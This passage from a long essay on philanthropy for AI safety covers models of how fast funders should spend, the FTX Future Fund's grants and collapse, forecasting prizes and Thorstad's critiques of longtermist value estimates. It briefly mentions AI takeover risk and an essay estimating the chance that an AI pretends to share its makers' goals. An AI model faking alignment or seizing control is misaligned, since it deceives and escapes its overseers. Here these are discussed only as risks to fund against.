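In the table, the harder safety is, the faster the funder should spend if AGI is near, and the slower she should spend if it is decades away. This is because the curve is S-shaped. When AGI is near, she has to spend quickly to reach the steep part of the curve, whereas with decades to spare she can let her money grow and reach it later.

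Cook and Corlouer estimated that donors were actually spending at most 3% a year. Open Philanthropy, for example, had $17.8 billion in total and spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021. Cook and Corlouer assumed that it had set aside at least a sixth of its money for AI. The low rate depends on that assumption, because if the share was a tenth, Open Philanthropy was spending about 4.5%.

### Where the gap comes from

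How fast donors should spend depends heavily on the value of money left over when AGI arrives. In the simple model, donors still want money after that, so they hold some back. In Cook and Corlouer's model, leftover money is worth nothing. An earlier version of the simple model made the same assumption, which led to much faster spending, sometimes of the entire budget at once. Neither assumption is obviously right. A world with safe AGI may be so rich that charity has little left to do, as Coefficient Giving has argued about global health, or money may determine who has a say in how people use the new technology.

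The models also differ in how money becomes research. In the simple model, donors can turn any sum into research instantly, so they lose nothing by saving for decades and spending it all in one year. Cook and Corlouer guessed that doubling a year's research budget produces only 23% more research. On that assumption, spending $10 billion in one year buys about twice as much research as spending $1 billion, while spending $1 billion a year for ten years buys ten times as much. This is a strong reason to start early and spread the money out, but it doesn't justify the highest spending rates, since Cook and Corlouer found that funders should spend even faster if returns diminish less steeply.

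The need for influence is another reason to spend now. Cook and Corlouer assumed that half of any influence disappears in under three years, as AI companies rise and fall. They also expected competition to raise the price of influence to up to 50 times its 2015 level.

The percentages are not quite comparable, because Cook and Corlouer assumed that the funder's money was growing by 20% a year, slowing to 8.5%. A fund growing by 20% can spend 12% and still get bigger. They based the 20% on a rise in effective altruist wealth from $10 billion in 2015 to $32.3 billion in 2022, but $17 billion of that belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt the month after they published. Without his money, growth was about 6 or 7% a year. They had also tried growth rates of 5% and 10%, which lowered the best spending rate, but it was still higher than the rate at which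 donors were spending.

The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook wrote that he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". In November 2022 he added a version that drew most of these inputs at random from ranges. In this version, the best constant spending rate was 4–6% a year, and the best plan with a single change in rate was to spend about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. He used few samples and called the results preliminary. They are much closer to the simple model's results, and a more reasonable guide for a funder who does not know which of the nine cases applies.

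Cook and Corlouer also built an alternate model of the community's whole capacity, including skills, people and trust as well as money. They used it to study when the community should stop building capacity and use it on work with immediate but short-lived benefits, such as adding safety features to current systems. In this model, the community should use up no more than about 3% of its capacity a year with a median AGI forecast of 2040 or 2050, and between 5% and 10% with a median of 2030. So a funder could spend her money quickly and still be patient, if most of it trains people who will be useful later. Mogensen's point that spending is hard to separate from investment applies here too, and a donor who worries about spending too early can partly avoid doing so by choosing such grants.

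Choosing the wrong spending rate matters much more in some scenarios than in others. Compared with spending a steady 4% a year, the best plan raised the discounted chance of success by about 39% with medium safety difficulty and a 2030 median, but by less than 2% with high safety difficulty and a 2050 median. These gains are relative, so a 39% gain would raise a 30% chance to about 42%.

The total amount of money mattered more. In one set of runs, the discounted chance of success was about 9% with $400 million, 32% with $4 billion and 67% with $40 billion. Between $4 billion and $40 billion, each added billion raised the chance by an average of roughly one percentage point, about a thousand times the effect that Greaves and MacAskill assumed. Most of the difference comes from the starting points. Greaves and MacAskill supposed a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, while Cook and Corlouer's medium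 case gives AGI only a 10% chance of going well if it arrives immediately. Cook and Corlouer's model shows how a funder who already accepts that estimate should time her spending, but it provides no evidence for the estimate.

They thought the model's biggest weakness was that it largely leaves out research the funder doesn't pay for. If universities and companies would solve the problem anyway, the funder's spending schedule hardly matters. The model also leaves out the possibility that her spending speeds up or delays AGI, which was the central worry about the OpenAI grant.

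### Which AGI date should a donor plan for?

A funder who is unsure when AGI will arrive might still concentrate on the early scenarios, because they leave less time for others to help and may carry a higher risk of AI takeover. Forethought's January 2026 research note, *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, disputes this. It defines leverage as a strategy's expected impact if a given scenario comes true, and compares scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. A donor should multiply the leverage in each scenario by its probability.

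The impact of work against AI takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. Preventing an AI takeover in 2027 is worth less if a small group then uses AI to seize power. Forethought expects the danger of such a power grab to be lower by 2035, because AI would probably improve more gradually and institutions would have more time to react. For 2045, it is more worried that China or another authoritarian state will lead.

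One of the note's two sets of estimates gives the 2027 scenario a 76% chance of avoiding an extreme concentration of power, a 97% chance of then avoiding other catastrophes, a 57% chance that people with good enough values have influence, and a 50% chance that they avoid serious mistakes in working out and combining those values. The product is 21%. The figures for 2035 are 80%, 96%, 65% and 55%, for a product of 27%. By these estimates, the future is about 30% more valuable in the 2035 scenario. The other set gives a difference of about 50%. A donor who could lower takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should therefore prefer to act on the 2027 scenario only if she could lower the risk there by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points.

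Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may meet that test. It doubts that funders do, because nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars before the end of 2027. By 2035, organisations will have had time to grow, and donors may be able to pay for large numbers of AI systems to do research under human control. Forethought advises funders who want to prevent takeover to plan for dates closer to 2035. It tentatively advises people who want to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing AI-assisted coups, to plan for 2045, because humans are more likely to avoid a takeover in that scenario.

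If AGI comes soon, outreach to school and university students, support for early-career politicians, and efforts to build up AI safety research in China all lose much of their value. Detailed plans that use existing safety techniques become more valuable, as do investments in today's leading AI companies, which competitors might overtake if AGI takes longer.

These estimates are fragile, and Forethought admits that the 2027 scenario could have come out ahead on a different day. The advice to plan for 2035 also doesn't mean saving until then. Students who start studying AI safety this year could be experienced researchers by 2035, but a donor who kept her money in the bank for those nine years would have nobody to hire.

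### What a better forecast is worth

If the date matters this much, a funder might pay for a better estimate of it. In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) used the earlier models to estimate how much the funder would gain from one. He compared short timelines (median 2027) with medium timelines from the forecasting site Metaculus (median 2039).

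At medium difficulty, if a funder goes from being nearly certain of the medium timelines to nearly certain of the short ones, and changes her spending to match, the discounted chance that AGI goes well rises by about 40% in relative terms, judged by her new beliefs (35% in the spending model and 45% in the capacity model). A funder who changes her mind in the other direction gains about 20%. Across all the cases, the largest gains went to a funder who had been very confident in short timelines, was wrong, and faced a hard safety problem, because she would otherwise have run out of money just before the years when it could have helped most.

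The gains shrink quickly when a funder's view changes less. Cook found almost no benefit if a funder's confidence in short timelines moved by less than ten percentage points, and very little even if it moved from 40% to 60%. Someone halfway between the two forecasts has a median of 2030 and puts a quarter of the probability after 2041, so she has to prepare for both short and medium timelines. Cook also thought donors were spending too little even if the medium timelines were right, so most of them could spend more without waiting for a better forecast.

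## 2021 to 2023: the FTX Future Fund and prizes for changing a funder's forecast

By 2022, a funder who wanted a better AGI forecast could afford to pay a lot for one. In August of that year, Vox counted roughly $26.6 billion backing effective altruism. Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune was about $12.8 billion, nearly half that sum. He had gone into trading and then founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX to give his earnings away.

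People in the movement often complained that they had too much money and too few good things to spend it on. In 2021 Bankman-Fried's foundation offered 10 to 25 effective altruists a trip to the Bahamas, up to six months' housing and $10,000 each. Money had been tighter around 2015, when a Vox journalist agreed to speak at one of the movement's conferences and asked for a flight and a hotel. The organisers replied that they were short of cash.

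When money is scarce, a grantmaker asks whether each project is better than the best one she would have to turn down. When she has more money than projects to fund, her time is scarcer than her money. It then makes little sense to spend a week checking a $20,000 grant if she could use that week to set up a project that can absorb $20 million.

### A fund built to spend

The FTX Future Fund (2022) launched in February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects. It planned to give at least $100 million that year and thought it could give up to $1 billion. It particularly wanted projects that could grow to use tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and it asked applicants how much money their project could productively use at its largest.

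Nick Beckstead, whose dissertation had defended the priority of the far future, ran the fund with MacAskill, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ketan Ramakrishnan. Two years earlier, MacAskill had argued for passing money on to better-informed people. Now he was helping to test ways of spending it fast. He had also seen a case for significant immediate spending, so the two positions are compatible, but the fund's plans reflect little of the case for waiting.

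The Future Fund's main experiment was to let other people choose grants. It gave more than 100 "regrantors" budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each. The fund checked their choices mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, usually within 72 hours. It also held an open call, which drew over 1,700 applications in three weeks.

By mid-June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million:

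| Who chose | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31 million |
| Staff, from the open call | 69 | $27 million |
| Staff, on their own initiative | 25 | $73 million |

Staff therefore gave out more than half the money in the ordinary way, by funding projects they heard of and liked. AI received more grants than any other area but only $20 million, or 15% of the total. The fund spent more on biological risks and recovery from catastrophe ($30 million) and on effective altruism ($34 million).

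The fund had promised $160 million by the start of September, about $30 million of it for work on AI, according to a New York Times report carried by The Seattle Times. The AI grants included $2 million for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, $1.25 million for the Alignment Research Center and $1.5 million for research at Cornell University.

According to the same report, Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had put more than $530 million into AI safety, spread over more than 70 recipients. At least $500 million of this, or about 94%, bought shares in Anthropic, an AI company that former OpenAI staff had founded in 2021. Unlike a grant, shares can be sold, possibly for more than they cost. Anthropic spent its money on building language models, which can cost tens of millions of dollars each, as well as on making them safe.

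This raises the same worry as Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, on a larger scale. OpenAI had much richer backers and probably didn't need that grant, but it is harder to believe that Anthropic would have grown as fast without Bankman-Fried. He led a round in which it raised $580 million, far more than investors were putting into other AI start-ups.

### The Worldview Prize

In September 2022 Beckstead announced prizes of up to $1.5 million for changing the fund's views on AI. He thought it quite possible that "all of this AI stuff is a misguided sideshow", that the fund should focus on AI even more, or that it was working on the wrong part of the problem. He suspected at least one of these was true, and wrote that finding out would change how the fund allocated hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

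By AGI he meant, roughly, AI that could transform the world as much as programs able to do any person's job for $25 an hour or less. He published his probabilities and the changes that would earn a prize:

| Claim | Beckstead's probability | Pays $500,000 if moved to | Pays $1.5 million if moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |
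| Existential catastrophe from loss of control, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |

These figures were his own and did not necessarily represent the views of his colleagues or donors. He called them fair betting odds and said they were not based on a detailed, well-confirmed model. He had started from priors like Davidson's, added Cotra's very wide range for the computation AGI might need, and allowed for continued progress in hardware and algorithms. Deep learning impressed him enough that he could not rule out AGI within five to ten years, but he had seen no argument that made him expect it that soon.

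He also described the shape of his forecast, which is enough to estimate the overall risk he saw. The yearly chance of AGI declined steadily to 2100, ending at about half its starting level. If the decline is linear over 77 years and the total is 60%, the chance starts at about 1% a year and ends at about 0.5%. This gives a figure very close to his 20% by 2043, and about 41% by 2070. Multiplying 41% by his 15% chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives by then gives roughly a 6% chance of both. Replacing the 15% with the prize thresholds of 7% and 35% gives about 3% and 14%. A grant that removes a fixed fraction of the risk would be worth five times as much at the higher threshold as at the lower one.

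Crossing the thresholds would not have taken much evidence. Going from 20% to 10% requires a Bayes factor of 2.25, and going from 20% to 45% requires about 3.3. MacAskill reckons that one good randomised trial supplies a factor of about three. Nobody can run a trial of whether AGI will arrive by 2043, but the comparison shows how willing Beckstead was to change his numbers.

The prize is a rare case of a funder saying in public which forecasts would move its money, but the fund did not say where the money would go. Someone who raised the 2043 figure to 45% might have persuaded the fund to spend more on AI, to spend it faster, or both. The prize had no upper threshold for AGI by 2100, which suggests that even certainty about AGI this century would not have changed the fund's plans much. None of the large prizes rewarded showing whether grants reduce the risk, so even a proof that safety research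 achieves nothing could not have won one.

The fund was also judging criticism of itself. Beckstead acknowledged that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit that the spending was a mistake. He therefore planned a second panel, made up of superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting events), which could recommend prizes of $200,000 or more for large changes in forecast that the fund had refused to reward. The contest was due to close on 23 December.

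### November 2022

Reynolds (2022) reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* that the fund's team resigned on Thursday 10 November. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, less than nine months after the fund's launch. The team cited "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity of the business operations" that had paid for its grants. Beckstead added a note to the contest page saying the prizes would very probably never be paid.

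Head Topics' *Sam Bankman-Fried Missed $35 Billion Anthropic Windfall After FTX Sold Stake* reports that $8 billion was missing from customers' accounts. Bankman-Fried had used the money for luxury property, political donations and investments, including one in Anthropic. A court convicted him on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

Some university researchers never received the money the fund had promised them, and others tried to return grants before a court could order them to, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's (2023) summary of a Reuters report. Such court-ordered repayments are called clawbacks, and those managing a bankrupt company's remaining assets can seek them to help repay its creditors. A lawyer quoted in The Seattle Times thought that charities were vulnerable to clawbacks and that companies that had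 received venture investments might be somewhat safer. One likely reason is that, unlike charities, those companies gave shares in return for the money, and the shares can be sold to repay creditors.

Clawbacks make it hard for a charity to protect itself. It can ask for a three-year grant up front, so the donor can't break the promise later, but then it has more to repay if the money turns out to be stolen. It can keep some of the grant in reserve, but then it can do less research. A small research group also can't audit a cryptocurrency exchange. The fund's managers were probably in a better position to ask questions, and many grantees would have taken their involvement as a sign that somebody had asked them.

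Relying on one donor is dangerous even if that donor is honest. Suppose ten donors supply equal shares of a field's money, and each has an independent 5% chance of going broke in a given year. The expected loss is 5% of the field's money, but the chance of losing at least half is only about 1 in 16,000. If one donor supplies half the money, that chance is at least 5%, although the expected loss is the same. Organisations can cope with a 5% cut, but many would have to close or lay off staff after a 50% cut. Having ten donors helps much less if they all own cryptocurrency, or shares in Anthropic, whose owners were expected to be major donors by 2026.

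The collapse is almost no evidence about when AGI will arrive. FTX was about as likely to lose its customers' money whether AGI was ten years away or a hundred, so the Bayes factor is close to one. Cotra and Davidson had also made their forecasts before the fund existed. A sceptic can fairly say that people who misjudged their largest donor may misjudge other things, including the value of their own grants. That is a reason to check their arguments more carefully, but it is not evidence about whether this century is decisive.

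### What became of the Anthropic shares

FTX and its sister trading firm, Alameda Research, originally received about 13.6% of Anthropic for $500 million, according to Minfin's *FTX продала акції Anthropic за $1,34 млрд* (2026). New investors had diluted the stake to about 7.8% by 2024, when a court allowed the bankruptcy managers to sell it. The managers had first reached a compromise with a group of customers who objected, the American Bankruptcy Institute reported. The largest buyer in the first sale was a fund tied to the Abu Dhabi government, which agreed to pay nearly $500 million, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*.

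The managers raised about $1.34 billion in all, 2.7 times what FTX had paid. At the closing price on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic went public, the same shares would have been worth about $43.3 billion, or about 87 times the original investment. Minfin notes that the managers could not have counted on that sum, because of taxes, limits on selling and the effect of such a large sale on the price.

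An honest donor who had held those shares would have had a strong reason to wait before giving. After an 87-fold return, each dollar spent at the end would need to do only a little over 1% as much good as a dollar spent at the start to match it, compared with 78% after five years at ordinary interest. AI shares also tend to do best if AI advances quickly, which is when a safety funder may most want the money. But this is a single, very successful investment chosen with hindsight, and buying the shares helped to pay for AI's advance. The gain also could not excuse Bankman-Fried, whom the judge compared to a thief who takes his loot to Las Vegas and bets it successfully.

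### Open Philanthropy tries again

Many people had already started work on entries for the Worldview Prize. Open Philanthropy (2022) did not want that work to go to waste, so it announced a smaller contest with different judges and rules. Open Philanthropy (2023) opened the contest in March 2023, offering $225,000 for essays on the probability of AGI by 2043, or on the probability of an existential catastrophe through loss of control if AGI arrived by 2070. Unlike the Worldview Prize, the contest did not tie prizes to thresholds. Two thirds of the marks were for changing a judge's beliefs and one third for clarifying the concepts behind them.

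The judges' initial probabilities of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%, the same two figures that Beckstead had said would significantly alter the Future Fund's thinking. Their initial probabilities of catastrophe given AGI ranged from about 5% to about 50%, which was wider than his thresholds. Two judges at opposite ends of that second range would disagree tenfold about the value of a grant that removed a fixed fraction of the risk. Some of the spread may reflect the choice of panelists, who included staff from both the global health and longtermist sides of Open Philanthropy.

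Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, named six winners out of 135 entries. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow shared a first prize for arguing that financial markets did not expect AGI within 30 years. People who expect to be much richer or dead soon have less reason to save, so widespread belief that AGI is near should push interest rates up. The three saw no sign of this and concluded that either AGI was not close or the markets were wrong.

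Several commenters on Schukraft's post chose the second answer. They thought it obvious that few investors had considered AGI, so their silence was little evidence of when it would come. One defender replied that investors have strong financial reasons to be right, so their view is some evidence, though not very strong. Matthew Barnett questioned the theory itself, because hopes of a longer life or a fear of missing out on great wealth could lead people to save more, which would lower interest rates.

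The other five winners wrote about the risk from AI rather than when it would arrive. Quintin Pope won the other first prize for arguing that human evolution is no evidence that an AI's abilities will suddenly advance faster than its good behaviour. David Wheaton estimated a less than 1% chance that an AI would, by default, pretend to share its makers' goals. Zach Freitas-Groff used comparable past cases to estimate the risk, and Michael Cohen argued that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe.

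Alex Bates broke the path to catastrophe into steps and combined survey answers about each one. He averaged the answers with a geometric mean of odds, which gives a lower result than simply averaging the probabilities. One commenter argued that he should have led with the simple average, which was 9.7% in his data. Another, Jaime Sevilla, defended geometric averaging because it has done better at combining different people's forecasts, but objected that Bates had treated the steps as independent. The choice of average matters for any donor who uses expected values. If she thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or 50%, the simple average is 25.5%, while the geometric mean of odds is about 9%. The simple average is the right one for her because she is calculating the expected benefit of a grant from her own uncertainty.

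The criticism seems to have changed little. Schukraft wrote that he would not interpret the winning entries "as collectively moving our views a ton". He added that the contest had looked for the best challenges to Open Philanthropy's outlook, so he was not surprised that the winners were more sceptical than the judges. He also said that the organisation had no single view to move. Readers asked which estimates had shifted, but the announcement gave no before-and-after probabilities and mentioned no change in grants.

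The judges gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for what they thought was the best recent challenge, a tournament it had run outside the contest from June to October 2022. Participants forecast existential risks and tried to persuade one another. Open Philanthropy had already recommended $6.3 million over three years for the institute's future research, about 20 times as much as all the prizes together.

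## 2021 to 2025: how much far-future value can a grant claim?

The essay contests mostly addressed how likely an AI catastrophe is, but a donor also has to decide how much preventing one is worth. Two people who agree on the probability can differ on the value by a factor of thousands because they expect humanity to last for very different lengths of time.

### What $100 buys

Greaves and MacAskill made the same calculation for asteroids and pandemics as for AI, using each of their three estimates of how many people are still to come. The smallest, 10^14, is ten billion people a century for 10,000 centuries. It assumes that nobody settles space or creates conscious computers. The larger estimates include some chance of these developments. Greaves and MacAskill take 10^27 as the number of people who could live in the Solar System before the Sun dies, so a one-in-a-billion chance of settling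 it is enough for an estimate of 10^18.

| Use of $100 | Lives saved if 10^14 are to come | If 10^18 | If 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety and policy | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| Bed nets (near-term benefits only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The asteroid row starts from a 1 in 150 million chance that an asteroid at least 10 km wide hits the Earth in the next century. Greaves and MacAskill assume that the impact would have a 1% chance of killing everyone, that early warning removes 5% of that danger, and that finding the remaining asteroids costs $1.2 billion. For pandemics, they take a 1 in 22,000 chance of extinction over the century and suppose $250 billion removes 1% of that risk. The AI row uses their guess that $1 billion removes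 1% of a 0.1% risk.

If 10^14 people are to come, the two causes with some data behind them are less cost-effective than bed nets. AI safety is 4,000 times as cost-effective as nets, but that figure rests on a guess. On these figures, a donor who prefers longtermist causes to nets has to rely either on that guess or on a much larger future that includes space settlement or digital minds.

### If the danger never passes

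Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, asks what follows if every century is as dangerous as many longtermists think this one is. He uses a model that Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski had developed. Every century has the same value v and the same probability r of extinction, and nothing after extinction has any value. The expected value of the world is then

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

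With a 20% risk per century, the world is worth four centuries. With a 0.1% risk, it is worth 999.

Now suppose a grant removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises from 1 − r to 1 − (1 − f)r, an increase of fr. Survival secures this century and a chance at all the later ones, which together are worth

v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v/r

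The grant is therefore worth fr × v/r = fv, which doesn't depend on the risk r. Halving a 20% risk and halving a 2% risk are both worth half a century of value, because when the risk is higher there is more of it to remove, but the future being protected is likely to be shorter. Even a grant that removed all of this century's risk would be worth only one century of value.

If we measure a grant's effect in percentage points of risk removed, the same effect is worth less when the risk is higher. A one-point cut is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20%, because it removes a twentieth of the risk, and 0.5v when the risk is 2%, because it removes half.

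In this model, with ten billion lives per century and a constant 20% risk, surviving this century is worth 50 billion lives instead of 100 trillion. Greaves and MacAskill's $1 billion AI grant, which lowers the risk by one in 100,000, then saves 500,000 lives, while the same money spent on nets saves 250,000. The AI grant still saves more lives, but only twice as many, instead of 4,000 times as many.

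Thorstad tried to recover the larger figure by relaxing the model's assumptions. If the Nth century from now is N² times as valuable as this one, removing a tenth of this century's 20% risk is still worth only 4.5 times the value of the present century. If every century is instead equally valuable, but a grant could somehow remove a tenth of the risk in all of them, the grant would be worth about 0.56 times the value of the present century.

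A time of perils has a much larger effect. Suppose that the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth 1,000 centuries instead of five, and cutting this century's risk by one point is worth about 10v instead of 0.05v. If the danger lasts for N centuries, including this one, a grant is worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × V_safe

where V_safe is the value of the world once it is safe. The first term is always less than v, so any enormous value has to come from the second. This table gives the value of removing a tenth of this century's 20% risk:

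| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

The chance of surviving 50 such centuries is about 1 in 70,000, so it hardly matters how safe the world would be afterwards. To justify very large spending by the length of the future, a donor therefore needs a reason to expect that today's high risk will soon fall and stay very low. Thorstad still allows that, without such a reason, reducing existential risk could be "quite valuable" at present levels of spending, but as one good cause among several.

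### Wisdom, wealth and other planets

Sagan and Ord both thought that humanity's power had grown faster than its wisdom, and that the danger would pass if wisdom caught up. Thorstad objects that neither says much about what would make us wiser or how far the risk would then fall. He considers political unity as an example. A world government would care about everyone, but two countries already each contain more than 15% of the world's people. He estimates that uniting the large countries would make reducing risk at most 20 times as important to those in charge. If the risk fell in proportion, it would drop from 20% to 1% a century, which is the top row of the table.

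This test leaves out an end to arms races between countries, which may be the main benefit of unity. But Thorstad is right that nobody has shown such unity is coming. He is similarly doubtful about patience. Some countries have appointed commissioners to speak for future generations, but voters may well reject a government that is much more patient than they are.

The second argument comes from Aschenbrenner's model of economic growth. Society divides its workers between making things to consume, C, and making the world safer, H. The yearly risk is

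δ = δ₀ × C^ε × H^(−β)

where δ₀ is a constant, ε measures how fast consumption raises the risk, and β measures how fast safety work lowers it. As people get richer, more consumption does less for them and they have more to lose, so the best policy moves workers into safety. Under suitable conditions, including that ε is not much larger than β, the risk rises at first and then falls towards zero, fast enough to give humanity a real chance of lasting billions of years. Some economists have proposed a similar curve for pollution, called a Kuznets curve.

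Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for a time of perils, but he thinks the model has the wrong cause of danger. In the model, danger comes from consumption, whereas people who fear AI and engineered viruses are worried about new technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system that pushes asteroids away from Earth could also push one towards it. The model also assumes that society spends the best possible amount on safety. But each country would prefer others to pay, and longtermists who complain that the world badly neglects existential risk can't easily assume that this will soon change.

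Settling space would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks over the next century at about 1 in 10,000, out of a total risk of 1 in 6. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would be safe from a hostile AI. Colonies around distant stars might have years of warning, but founding enough of them would take many millennia, and by then we would be in the last column of the table.

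### Could AI end the danger?

Thorstad notes in a footnote that AI might end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that can manage the risks, but he thinks the question is too large for the paper. This is the most relevant argument here, and it is close to what the most important century hypothesis claims, since a society that AI made permanent might also be permanently safe from extinction.

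AI systems that did what people intended could plausibly reduce other risks. They could watch for new pathogens, design vaccines within days and check that every country was keeping its treaties. Backup copies could keep them running indefinitely, as in MacAskill's account of lock-in. The danger from AI may also come mostly at the start, because if the first superintelligent systems are safe, any hostile system built later would have to defeat them.

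But an AI powerful enough to protect everyone could also kill everyone, so this argument needs alignment to work very well. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne call the hope that it will "the alignment survival story". They have raised a series of challenges to it, including that AI systems will form goals that conflict with ours. If several powers have advanced AI, it may keep producing new weapons as well as defences. If one power controls it all, humanity may be safe from extinction but ruled by a dictator. A donor has to multiply V_safe by how good life would be in such a world.

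She can still work out how likely lasting safety has to be. The next table uses Greaves and MacAskill's guess that $1 billion lowers the risk by one in 100,000, with ten billion lives per century. In the table, the risk is 20% this century and then either falls to 0.1% for good or stays at 20%.

| Chance that surviving this century brings lasting safety | Value of surviving it, in centuries | Lives saved by $1 billion | Compared with nets |
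|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 500,000 | 2 times |
| 1% | 15 | 1.5 million | 6 times |
| 10% | 105 | 10 million | 42 times |
| 100% | 1,000 | 100 million | 400 times |

A 10% chance of lasting safety gives about a tenth of the value that certainty would, which is still 21 times the value with no chance. So a donor can act on the time of perils without believing in it. How likely lasting safety has to be depends on how much we assume money lowers the risk. If $1 billion lowers it by one in ten million instead of one in 100,000, every figure in the last column falls by a factor of 100, and nets are the better use of money unless the chance of lasting safety is roughly 25% or more.

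The value of her grant depends on how likely lasting safety is if the grant makes the difference. If a grant prevents an AI takeover, the surviving world has very advanced AI, which may make lasting safety more likely than in a world that never built such systems. But if the world survived only because an emergency measure worked once, the next system may be just as dangerous.

AI could also raise the value of survival without reducing the risk. Suppose AI leads to digital people, and every century after this one holds 1,000 times as much value, but the risk stays at 20% per century. Surviving this century is then worth about 4,000 present centuries, because we can expect four more centuries after it. Cutting this century's risk by one point is worth 40v, four times as much as in the case where the danger ends. Growth in Thorstad's models is far slower than this. The case for very large spending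 therefore doesn't need a time of perils if AI makes the future vastly larger within a century or two, but it then depends on the disputed forecasts of explosive growth.

### Other dangers and smaller populations

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) criticises published estimates, first for treating humanity's survival over an immense period as one event. Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth for as long as it stays habitable, and multiplied the total number of lives by a very small increase in the chance of humanity surviving that long. Thorstad replies that if the risk is the same in every century, even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long requires a risk of less than two in a million per century. This is a fair warning that such a future requires very low risk, but it has less force against someone who expects a time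 of perils, because she thinks one dangerous century accounts for most of the total risk.

The second error is to ignore other dangers. The estimate that $250 billion would remove 1% of the risk from pandemics comes from biosecurity researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They used three methods to estimate the risk, and assumed that ten billion people would live on Earth for a million years if no pandemic killed them. But people saved from a pandemic could still die out in a nuclear war or an AI takeover. Thorstad redid the calculation with a total risk of 20% a century. He first assumed, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie had, that the spending would reduce pandemic risk in every century, and then that it would do so only in this century.

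| Method of estimating the risk | Original cost per year of life | With other dangers | With other dangers, this century only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk | $0.13–5 | $50–200 | $250–1,000 |
| Lowest risk | $31–1,600 | $12,500–625,000 | $60,000–3.1 million |
| In between | $18–50 | $7,100–20,000 | $35,000–100,000 |

Global health charities can buy a year of life for about $100, which is cheaper than all three estimates in the last column. If the total risk is 1% instead of 20%, then under the highest-risk method this century's spending buys a year of life for $13–50, which is again cheaper than the charities.

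Thorstad's third complaint is that longtermists count how many people the Earth or the galaxy could hold and assume that many will live. Women now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than five in 1965, and in most rich countries the figure has been below two for decades. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears projected that if the average settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. With 30 billion lives at stake, Greaves and MacAskill's AI grant would save 300,000, barely more than nets would. However, forecasts of birth rates over many centuries are very uncertain, and Thorstad leaves out digital minds, which Karnofsky expected advanced AI to make possible.

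Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, replied that these corrections are far too small to matter much. The blogger supposes a 10% chance that humanity can ever reach near-zero risk, and a 10% chance that, after escaping one catastrophe, it avoids all the others until it gets there. Together these divide the value of preventing a catastrophe by 100. A 1% chance that people will want to fill the universe divides it by another 100. If the future could hold 10^52 people, dividing by 10,000 still leaves the equivalent of 10^48.

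Thorstad answers that the corrections combine with each other and with other objections, so each needs to remove only part of the value. This works well if the future holds 10^14 lives, because reducing the value by a factor of 10,000 is then enough to put bed nets ahead of the AI grant. It can't work for 10^52 lives, because no realistic set of objections could reduce the value enough. A donor who accepts the larger number has to decide whether a small chance of such a future should determine where she gives.

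### How long must an effect last?

Christian Tarsney's epistemic challenge to longtermism, as the Global Priorities Institute summarises it, is that the long-run effects of our actions may be too unpredictable to guide our decisions. Donors who funded a new religious order in 1300 probably changed the modern world in some way, but they could not have known how.

Greaves and MacAskill accept that long-run effects become unimportant in some decisions, but they deny that this happens when a society decides how to spend its money. They argue that some projects could affect which of several persistent states the world ends up in, meaning states that tend to last for an extremely long time once reached. Extinction is one, the survival of a resilient civilisation is another, and rule by a superintelligent AI might be a third. A grant that changes which of these we end up in has effects that do not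 fade quickly, and their case needs only one such opportunity. Thorstad's *The scope of longtermism* (2021) argues that far-future benefits greatly outweigh near-term ones in fewer decisions than many longtermists suppose, which is compatible with Greaves and MacAskill finding one.

Tarsney's model measures how persistent such a state must be. It compares two ways to spend $1 million. One certainly provides 10,000 years of healthy life, about what global health work achieves. The other raises the probability that humanity survives the next thousand years by p. People then settle the stars in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light. The value of the second option is

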